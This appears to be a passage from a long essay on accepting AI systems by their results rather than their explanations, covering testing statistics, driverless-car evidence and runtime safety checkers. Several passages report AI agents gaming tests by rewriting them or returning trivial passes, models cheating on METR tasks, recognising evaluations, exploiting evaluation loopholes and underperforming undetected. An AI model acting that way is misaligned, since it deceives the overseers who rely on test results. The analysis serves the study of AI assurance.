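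Suppose 100 hospitals each see a patient with the same rare disease, and each doctor independently has a 10% chance of missing it. On average, ten hospitals miss the disease, and the chance that all 100 miss it is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Now suppose all 100 use the same network, and there is a 10% chance that it can't recognise the disease. The average number of misses is still ten, but either every hospital finds the disease or none does. A comparison of average error rates would show no difference between the doctors and the network.

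The patient also loses the benefit of a second opinion. If two independent doctors examine her, the chance that both miss the disease is only 1%, but going to a second hospital that uses the same network doesn't reduce the chance of a missed diagnosis. Likewise, a defendant who asks another judge to reconsider his bail gains little if both judges follow the same model. Stadelmann and colleagues make a similar point about conflicts, comparing rivals who rely on similar AI systems to rivals who share an adviser.

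This objection applies to ordinary software too. If a company restarted a thousand valve controllers on the same day, the faulty millisecond counter would make them all fail 49.7 days later. The risk of simultaneous failure is one reason to demand more evidence for an autopilot than for any one pilot.

Human errors are not as independent as the example assumes, either. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Until then, a woman who asked for a second opinion would probably have heard the same advice from another surgeon with the same training.

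One large advantage of copies is that a developer who finds a fault can correct it in all of them at once, whereas no one can update every doctor overnight. The advantage is smaller if the fault does harm in many places before anyone notices it, or if retraining a neural network introduces a new fault into every copy.

### Medicines that nobody understood

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure how it works. In both cases, doctors had good evidence that the drug helped. The best such evidence comes from a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the treatment or an alternative and compare the outcomes.

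Medical explanations have also often turned out to be wrong. Researchers once had reasons to expect high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a large trial early because people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach the market, though most began with a plausible account of why they should work. On this view, a hospital should choose a network with good trial results over a system with a good explanation.

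The analogy is better for some roles than for others. A structural engineer can explain every beam in a bridge because the mechanics are well understood, and we would not accept a bridge just because similar ones had mostly stayed up. Pressure vessels, like bridges, are better understood than moods, so the plant's owner has less excuse for installing a valve controller that nobody can explain.

A drug such as lithium also stays the same after researchers test it, whereas the provider of a hosted model may replace the model without notice. Developers can deal with this by freezing the model and running a new trial for each new version, although the trials would cause delays.

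Even a frozen model can start making mistakes when the world changes, however. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a military system that learned from past conflicts to associate a pattern of activity with hostile forces. By the time the army uses it, a civilian supply operation is producing the same pattern, so the system recognises the pattern correctly but recommends the wrong target. Doctors face a milder version, because their patients are often older or sicker than the people in clinical trials. But human bodies change slowly, and apart from bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, few things in medicine adapt in ways that make a treatment stop working.

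Drug trials and AI tests differ most in what they measure. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, while an AI test often measures how well the system's outputs match stored records. Testing the pneumonia model against such records did not reveal its danger to asthma patients. A trial comparing admissions guided by the model with ordinary admissions would have measured that danger. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Anyone who defends an AI system by comparing it to lithium should therefore be able to produce evidence like lithium's trials, rather than a high benchmark score.

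### Reliable without being transparent

A woman can recognise her sister across a station without being able to say how. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that her belief is justified because the process that produced it usually gets things right, a theory called process reliabilism. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends this theory to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) had earlier discussed trust in medical AI.

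Under Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, its makers must specify, code, implement and maintain it in line with what Durán calls reliability indicators. He sorts these into the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes by which a community comes to regard it as reliable.

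One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Someone who wants transparency would trace how the system linked the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells. Durán would ask whether the system meets the indicators, which someone can check without tracing those links.

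He doesn't think accuracy is enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given a random photo from each group, it would rate the criminal's as more likely to be criminal about 95% of the time. They then retrained the network with the labels assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. They took this as evidence that the original result was real.

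The check suggests that the network had found a difference between the two sets of photographs, but it doesn't show that the difference had anything to do with crime. If the people in one set had been told not to smile, for example, the network could have scored well by detecting smiles. Durán notes that developers can also produce high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully. He adds that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well even though it was wrong about how they move. By his standard, the face classifier is unreliable despite its score.

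That seems right, but it means Durán isn't judging by results alone. His indicators include expert competence and good scientific practice, so he cares how people built the system, even if he doesn't ask to see inside it. DO-178C, the aviation guidance, is partly similar in calling for evidence of how developers planned and checked their work. Computational reliabilism also shares a weakness with DO-178C, in that it is hard to say how much reliability any one indicator adds.

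The definition is also too loose for critical roles. A valve that opens "most of the time" could stay shut on one demand in three, but the plant needs it to fail on fewer than one in 150. Durán describes what justifies a scientist in believing a result, and a scientist can usually check a surprising result before anyone gets hurt. For a critical role, the definition needs to state a failure rate and some way to measure it.

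### Code accepted on hidden tests

Some programmers already accept software on results alone. StrongDM sells software that controls employees' access to company systems. In July 2025, its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues set up a team in which AI agents do all the programming. According to McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), the team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code.

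The agents soon took shortcuts. A program containing only "return true" will pass a badly designed test while doing nothing useful, and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match its code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", each describing something a user wants to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. Another LLM can judge how a run went. The team measures success by "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

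To run enough scenarios, the team had agents build working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs. It can now run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

The programmer Simon Willison visited StrongDM’s AI team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, an expensive but very effective way to find faults in ordinary software. He was surprised that StrongDM used the method for security software, which he calls the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed LLM code.

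Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it. Having one person test another's program is useful largely because the tester brings different assumptions. Hiding the scenarios stops an agent from copying the answers, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that the author and the judge share. An LLM that misunderstood the rule for aircraft maintenance could write the mistake into a program and then approve it when acting as the judge.

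StrongDM has a partial answer for its imitations of other companies' services. Jay Taylor, who created them, said he tests them against popular software libraries that customers use to connect to the real services. If a library doesn't work with the imitation, the agents have misunderstood something. A person who writes the scenarios also adds a point of view that the agents don't have.

Satisfaction is an awkward measure for security software, though. A product that satisfies the user in 99.9% of runs may be pleasant to use, but an attacker will look for the remaining 0.1% and use it every time. McCarthy's account explains the method but gives no satisfaction scores or failure rates from customers, so it doesn't show how well the method works. He also suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month, which would probably pay for another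 engineer to read some of the code.

If a software error that no person saw lets an intruder in, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller is liable. Stanford Law School notes that sellers of such software still use the old contract terms, which disclaim nearly all responsibility. A seller who trusts the software's results could offer a warranty tied to them, but in February 2026 nobody had done so, partly because insurers had no category for such a product. A warranty of this kind would be better evidence of the seller's confidence than a manifesto. It would also partly answer the complaint that a doctor can lose her licence while a model faces no such penalty, since the company behind the model would have to pay.

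### The cost of saying no

If a hospital turns down a diagnostic AI system, its patients will get their diagnoses from people, who also make mistakes. The philosopher London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. Researchers quoted by the British Psychological Society argue that it may harm society to hold accurate but opaque algorithms to higher standards than less accurate people, whom we only imagine we understand. The society's article adds the sensible condition that someone has to show the algorithm is more accurate.

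Suppose 1,000 patients at a group of hospitals have cancers that show on a scan. The doctors miss 100 of them, and a network would miss 60 while raising no more false alarms than the doctors do. Rejecting the network would mean 40 more missed cancers. A hospital director who rejects it because nobody can read its weights ought to be able to explain that decision to the 40 additional patients whose cancers are missed.

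But the network's 60 misses won't all be among the doctors' 100. If only 30 patients are in both groups, switching to the network saves 70 people and harms 30 others whom the doctors would have diagnosed. Fewer cancers are missed overall, but the 30 people harmed by the switch may have a grievance, especially if their cancers were obvious to any doctor.

The hospital could also use both. If the doctors and the network read every scan separately and the hospital follows up anything that either finds, it misses only the 30 cancers that both overlook. It helps that the machine's errors are strange, because two readers catch more cancers together when they fail on different patients. This produces more false alarms, and the benefit disappears if the doctors look at the network's answer first and agree with it.

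The harm from refusing an AI system also depends on the alternatives. It is high in a region with no radiologists. It is close to zero for the pressure valve, where a dozen readable lines of code already suffice, and it may be small for bail, where three readable rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. A comparison between AI and unaided people omits these simple programs and rules.

### Safe overall, and fair to one person

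The results discussed so far have been totals, such as cancers missed or valves that failed to open. Totals are all that matter for a valve until something goes wrong, because no one is owed an explanation each time it opens. But a defendant in jail is entitled to know why they are there, and a system's overall record can't explain an individual decision.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge cited scores from the COMPAS software when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis couldn't find out how the software had calculated the scores, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because the judge had other grounds for it. If the scores had been right about 90% of defendants, that would be useful to know when deciding whether to buy the software, but Loomis still couldn't have known whether he was among the other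 10%, or whether a clerk had entered another man's arrest in his file. He could have found such a mistake only if he knew what had counted against him.

Zerilli and colleagues agree that the power to review official decisions is part of the rule of law, and they point out that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing the basis for it. Their complaint about double standards concerns the kind of explanation people demand, so it doesn't justify a court in giving no explanation at all.

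Patients are in a different position, because they can refuse. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain how it works, but she can say that it prevents relapses in many people with the same illness and that it may damage the kidneys. Knowing these results is usually enough for a patient to decide. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI comes to surpass doctors in accuracy, doctors will have at least some obligation to follow its verdicts, though they often can't understand how it reached them. This is easier to accept for a diagnosis than for a choice of treatment. A network that recommends surgery may have learned to maximise years of life, while the patient would prefer a shorter life without a disability. She can't tell whether the recommendation suits her unless someone can tell her what the network maximises.

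The patient and the defendant need a reason that they can dispute and that affected the outcome. They don't need to see the system's weights. If a court's system recommends refusing bail and gives two missed court dates as the reason, the defendant's lawyer should be able to have the file run again without those dates. If the system still recommends refusal, the missed dates didn't determine the recommendation, and the court should give the defendant a better explanation.

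## How much testing and field experience would be enough?

When people accept an AI system because of its results, the amount of testing and field experience they need depends mostly on how rare its failures have to be. A few hundred tests can support a claim of at most one failure in a hundred uses, but no feasible amount of testing can support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours.

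### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose engineers test the pressure valve n times and it opens every time. If its true probability of staying shut is p, and no test affects another, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

When np equals 3, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%. If p were greater than 3/n, that chance would be even lower, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

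The valve must fail on no more than one demand in 150, so the engineers need about 450 successes in a row. At ten minutes per test, that takes just over three days. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, they need about 3,000 successes. If one test fails and they leave the system unchanged, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 4,700 tests in total with no second failure. If they repair the system, they must start counting again because the repaired system is a new one.

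Systems that fail fairly often are the easiest to judge by results. The network that misses 60 of 1,000 cancers probably has a true miss rate between 4.5% and 7.5%, which is enough to show that it finds more cancers than doctors who miss 100. Collecting the cases takes the most effort. If six in every thousand people scanned have cancer, a hospital group needs about 167,000 scans to collect 1,000 cases. A study that large is feasible, so the case for relying on results is strong here.

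### A billion hours

Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, they would still need about 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at the required failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

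They also worked out how little a short test tells an engineer about the future. If she knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people may quibble with the way the formula represents complete ignorance, but no reasonable alternative closes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

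Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies of it at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Testing also shows engineers what to repair, but fixing faults until a program reaches the target would take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs in an earlier experiment. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. If the trend continued, finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

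Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only by running the repaired program for a long time.

Simulation can shorten testing by skipping the idle time between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could test a system that receives one input a day to this level in about 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their own earlier paper and agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible.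 The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether it marks the results correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that people kept citing them for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on what its owner can afford.

### When the same test can pass and fail

Arithmetic supports Boiten's point that one pass proves little if a system's output varies between runs. A test that fails on 1% of runs has about a 90% chance of passing ten times in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 passes in a row.

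This doesn't always mean more test runs. If the tester wants to know how often the valve controller fails in ordinary use, she can draw 3,000 demands at random from real operation and run each one once. Each run then samples variation in the controller as well as the plant, so the 3/n limit covers both.

Testing takes more runs when the controller must handle particular situations correctly every time. Suppose the plant's engineers list 500 dangerous situations, such as a pressure surge during a power cut. With a deterministic controller, they run each situation once. With a non-deterministic one, they need about 150,000 runs to test each situation 299 times, and about 1.5 million to lower the limit on each situation's failure rate to one in 1,000. If the controller failed on 1% of runs in all 500 situations, about 25 situations would still show no failures in 299 runs.

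The repeats also have to cover the conditions that cause the variation, such as how busy a shared server is. A tester who runs all 299 repeats on a quiet Sunday night may get the same answer every time and still not know whether the answers vary when the server is busy on Monday morning.

### What inspecting the design is worth

Engineers usually start with some knowledge of a system. Suppose inspectors have studied a conventional controller and are 90% confident that it has no dangerous faults. It then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the plant's owner wants to know whether it will run for another 5,000.

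If the inspectors are right that the system has no faults, it will certainly run for the next 5,000 hours without failing. If they are wrong, its chances depend on how often the faults cause failures, which nobody knows. A method called conservative Bayesian inference assumes the least favourable rate. A fault that caused a failure every hour would already have shown up, and one that caused a failure every million hours would be unlikely to cause one in the next 5,000. The least favourable rate lies in between, at about one failure in 2,700 hours.

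A controller with such a fault would have a 69% chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours, so the clean run reduces the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 7%. If the fault is there, the controller has a 16% chance of surviving the next 5,000 hours. The overall chance of another 5,000 clean hours is therefore at least 94%. Without the inspection, the formula for complete ignorance would give 17%.

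*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how confident the inspectors must be beforehand that the system has no dangerous faults in order to support different claims. The first column of the table gives the amount of future operation as a multiple of the failure-free operation so far, and the other columns give the prior confidence needed.

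| Future running | For 90% confidence of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times the past | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal to the past | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times the past | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times the past | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times the past | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the lower rows, most of the final confidence comes from the inspection. To be 95% confident in the system over ten times as much running, the inspectors must already be 93% confident that it has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such strong beliefs need a scientific basis.

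One possible basis for confidence is the maker's record. If a company has used the same methods for n systems and all of them reached the required safety, the probability that the next one will reach it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge. Ten successes give 92%. But someone has to establish that the ten earlier systems were that safe, and the new one has to be similar to them. An AI company that trains each model with more data and new methods would struggle to show that similarity.

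Knowledge of the design is a better basis for confidence, but it isn't available for a neural network. Bishop and colleagues note that machine learning undermines the established methods of checking that software meets its requirements. Developers usually know that their network makes some mistakes, so they can't claim it is free of faults. At best, they can claim some confidence that dangerous mistakes are very rare.

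Developers of a driverless car can gain some useful confidence before it enters service from simulations, closed tracks and comparisons with similar systems. For a small network, they may also have proofs of some properties. But if this prior confidence is weak, a good record justifies extending use for only a short time. If inspectors are 50% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, ten months without a failure justify 95% confidence in only the next two months. The owner may do better to add a simpler checker, so that the network itself doesn't have to be so reliable.

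### Starting with a small fleet

The first few aircraft won't fly a billion hours, so nobody needs a billion hours of evidence on the first day of service. Makers can build up the evidence in stages, a method called bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year. If inspection and a period of running without failure together justify claims about ten times as much future running, its makers need only 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in about six weeks. If nothing fails in the first year, those 100,000 hours support claims about the next million, and so on.

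A growing fleet uses up its allowance quickly. Suppose each hour of past running supports five more. With a fixed fleet, one clean year supports the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total running time grows with the square of the time since the start, so after t years the allowance lasts for another h years, where

(t + h)² = 6t²

This makes h about 1.45t. One year without failures then supports only about a year and a half of operation. Operators can use such formulas to decide how fast to expand. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a company starts with one test car, moves to three after a month and to nine a month later. After the third month, it can run the nine cars for another 4.3 months before it exceeds the accepted risk of 10%.

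According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider some process like this inevitable, because any claim of very high safety has a real chance of being wrong. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, argues in *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) that schemes for bootstrapping from test miles "won't work the way you hope they will". He adds that testing a car without a driver is itself unsafe, and that bootstrapping doesn't change this.

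Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, but accepts it when the makers have good reasons for confidence beforehand. They concede that early users face a greater risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is already tolerable and each year without a failure lowers the estimated risk further.

This is a good reply for an aircraft whose design people have inspected. It helps much less with a driverless car, because people disagree about the prior confidence. The early risk also falls on people who didn't choose to use the car. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, says the main ethical issue is who decides on deployment, and on what evidence. According to a student's notes on the talk, he added that other road users never agreed to the tests.

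### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to show that they were safe. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

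Real cars will eventually be involved in deaths, and the test distance needed then grows quickly. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the study's abstract, which says that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

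In a mailing-list discussion that included Chambers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" (quoted in Chambers, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, co-author of the 1993 paper, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show *before* anyone allowed mass use. Jones's calculation requires 100,000 cars to be on the road already, which would need the permission that the test was meant to justify.

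Prior confidence reduces the testing needed here too. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles without a death would be enough for someone already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target, though that is a bold belief to hold about an untried car.

Waiting also leads to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. In 2017 RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* modelled 500 possible futures. Introducing driverless cars early saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long run, and in most of them in the near term. One scenario starts with cars 10% safer than the average driver. The argument for introducing them early is strong if we know that they are 10% safer, but even 8.8 billion miles of driving would be too few to measure so small a difference in deaths.

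The number of test miles needed also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Koopman notes that in 2019 there were 0.51 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.73 in South Carolina. A company would need about 590 million miles without a death to show that its cars match the Massachusetts rate, but only about 170 million to match South Carolina's. These averages also include drunk drivers, speeding drivers and old cars, so a new self-driving car that only matches them may be more dangerous than a sober person driving a new car.

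Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the best-documented record so far. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed analysis in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They compared the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in the parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin where the taxis drove. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's own figures up to June 2025 cover 96 million miles, with 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse and 80% fewer causing any injury.

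These are large reductions, measured on real streets. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the human figures need an adjustment for crashes that nobody reports to the police, but neither problem seems likely to explain a difference of 80% or more. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are less likely than the average driver to be in a crash that injures someone on the kinds of street where they drive, even though nobody can read the neural networks inside them.

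The record shows much less about deaths. At the American average, human drivers would cause about one death in 96 million miles. Even if no one had died in a crash involving a Waymo car over that distance, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 3.1 per 100 million miles, almost three times that average. A car that avoids nine in ten serious crashes probably avoids most fatal ones too, but this is inferred from injuries and would not hold if the remaining crashes were unusually deadly.

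The public may also expect driverless cars to be far safer than the average human driver. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said it would be a disaster if driverless cars killed even 320 people a year in Germany, a tenth of the present number of road deaths. They think a plausible target is 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a 100-fold improvement from deaths alone would take about 27 billion miles of driving without a death.

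### When test results don't carry over

The 3/n limit applies only if the tests resemble the system's later work. First, testers must draw cases at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations that arise in use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using the system haphazardly doesn't achieve this. If 3,000 valve tests all begin with a restart, none will run long enough to reach the fault in the millisecond counter. Similarly, driving a car millions of miles in Phoenix doesn't show how it handles snow.

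Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers don't know how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. A hospital with older, rural patients has to test a diagnostic system on them, because it can't just apply a correction to the results from a city clinic.

Testers also need correct criteria for passing. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automated tests that check whether a model has solved them. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The flawed tests lowered models' scores and the leaked problems raised them, so no simple correction gives the true score. A benchmark with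 this many errors can still show that one model is much better than another, but it can't support a claim that a model fails on fewer than one problem in 100.

A model can also pass tests by cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR didn't regard these figures as robust. An operator who saw only the number of passes would not have known about the cheating.

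Evidence also loses much of its value when the system changes. Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that altering one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. His example is Cloudflare's worldwide outage of July 2019, which one bad firewall rule caused. His claim is too strict as a general rule, because engineers can sometimes show that a change to ordinary code affects only one part of a program. It is closer to the truth for neural networks, where retraining can affect any output. Changing an LLM's temperature setting or instructions can have similarly wide effects.

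A system still needs to change, though, so that its faults can be repaired. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults in service makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. A company can repeat 3,000 automated tests overnight for each new version, but it can't repeat Waymo's 96 million miles on the road, which themselves cover more than one version of the software. Strigini accepts that real systems and their surroundings rarely stay the same, but he still finds the calculation useful because assuming no changes gives the best case. If there would be too little evidence even without changes, there is certainly too little with them.

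An LLM may behave differently because it is being tested, a problem that hardly arises with ordinary software. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people. A score of 0.83 means that the model would rank a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time.

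Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. GPT-6 Astra can also underperform without being detected.

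Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help with this. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, three million clean results are no better evidence of how it will behave in real use than 3,000. This is less of a worry for a small valve network, because a pressure reading contains almost nothing that would distinguish a test from an emergency.

Operators can make a test harder for an LLM to detect by using real work. A plant could send its live sensor records to an LLM-based adviser for a year while its engineers kept making the decisions, then compare the adviser's recommendations with theirs. Because the inputs would be real, they would contain little that marked them as a test. But the trial would cover only the emergencies that happened that year, and a well-run plant may have none.

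## Can a simpler, trusted checker make an unproven AI component acceptable?

If neither proof nor a feasible amount of testing can show that an AI component is reliable enough, engineers can design the system so that the component doesn't need to be that reliable. The component proposes an action, a separate, conventionally built program (a runtime checker) tests the proposal against known limits, and a simple fallback takes over if the proposal fails. The AI can then stay variable, unreadable and unproven, as long as the checker catches its dangerous outputs and the fallback works.

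The US Air Force already uses a checker of this kind with human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student passed out during a hard turn in an F-16. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A program called Auto GCAS calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. To do this, the program had to calculate where the jet was heading, but it didn't have to detect what was wrong with the pilot.

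### From proposal to fallback

Suppose the plant's owner puts a neural network in charge of the heater under the pressure vessel, because it saves fuel. The pressure must never exceed 3 bar. The owner keeps the old sensor, the dozen lines of code and the valve, and adds a command that cuts off the heater. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number F3269, sets out this kind of design for drones. Applied to the vessel, the sequence is:

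1. An input manager checks that the sensor data make sense, for example that the pressure hasn't jumped by a bar in a millisecond.
2. The network sets the heater's power.
3. A safety monitor compares the pressure with a trigger threshold, which is lower than the limit that the vessel must never exceed.
4. If the pressure reaches the threshold, the monitor operates a switch that disconnects the network. The recovery function then cuts off the heater and opens the valve.
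5. Once the pressure is back to normal, the monitor may return control to the network.

The threshold has to be below the limit because recovery takes time. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.15 bar a second and the valve takes up to two seconds to open, the pressure can climb another 0.30 bar after the trigger. The monitor reads the sensor five times a second, so it may detect the rise 0.2 seconds late, which adds 0.03 bar. If the sensor can also read 0.05 bar too low, the threshold must be no higher than 3 − 0.38 = 2.62 bar. A threshold of 2.6 bar is therefore low enough. The calculation assumes that the network keeps the heater at full power, so the result holds for any network.

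A checker has to act while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

In what control engineers call the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the plant, a baseline controller stays in reserve, and a decision module chooses between them. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and credit Lui Sha with summing up the idea in 2001 as using "simplicity to control complexity". Engineers certify only the baseline controller and the decision module beforehand, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). The baseline controller doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced one. For example, it could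 keep a heated vessel intact by shutting down the heater, even though this produces nothing useful.

In the traditional version, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after taking over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that lets the neural controller regain control and retrains it during operation to make fewer unsafe proposals. The paper tests this on a small rover and on an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. Returning control needs a margin of its own. If the vessel's network took over again at 2.59 bar, control might switch back and forth every few seconds, so the owner might wait until the pressure drops to 2.3 bar before returning control.

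Even the baseline controller can be unproven. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) have the decision module check the baseline controller's escape plan each time. If the new plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. They prove that this keeps groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issue unsafe commands.

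### What the checker costs

Nagarajan and colleagues write that the checker's parts need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If a failure of the network could destroy an aircraft, engineers must build the monitor, switch and recovery function to level A. The benefit is that these parts are much smaller than the network and engineers can read them.

The checker also has to cover every situation in which the AI operates. For each one, Nagarajan and colleagues require a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid the AI from operating in that situation. For example, a drone that recovers by parachute might have to stay away from motorways.

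Retraining a network invalidates much of the evidence from earlier tests. A large benefit of the checker is that the safety argument still holds, because it never depended on how the network behaves. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can change the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. They warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. A network that triggered a shutdown every hour would be useless, and each shutdown would be another chance for the valve to stick.

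### How much credit should the AI get?

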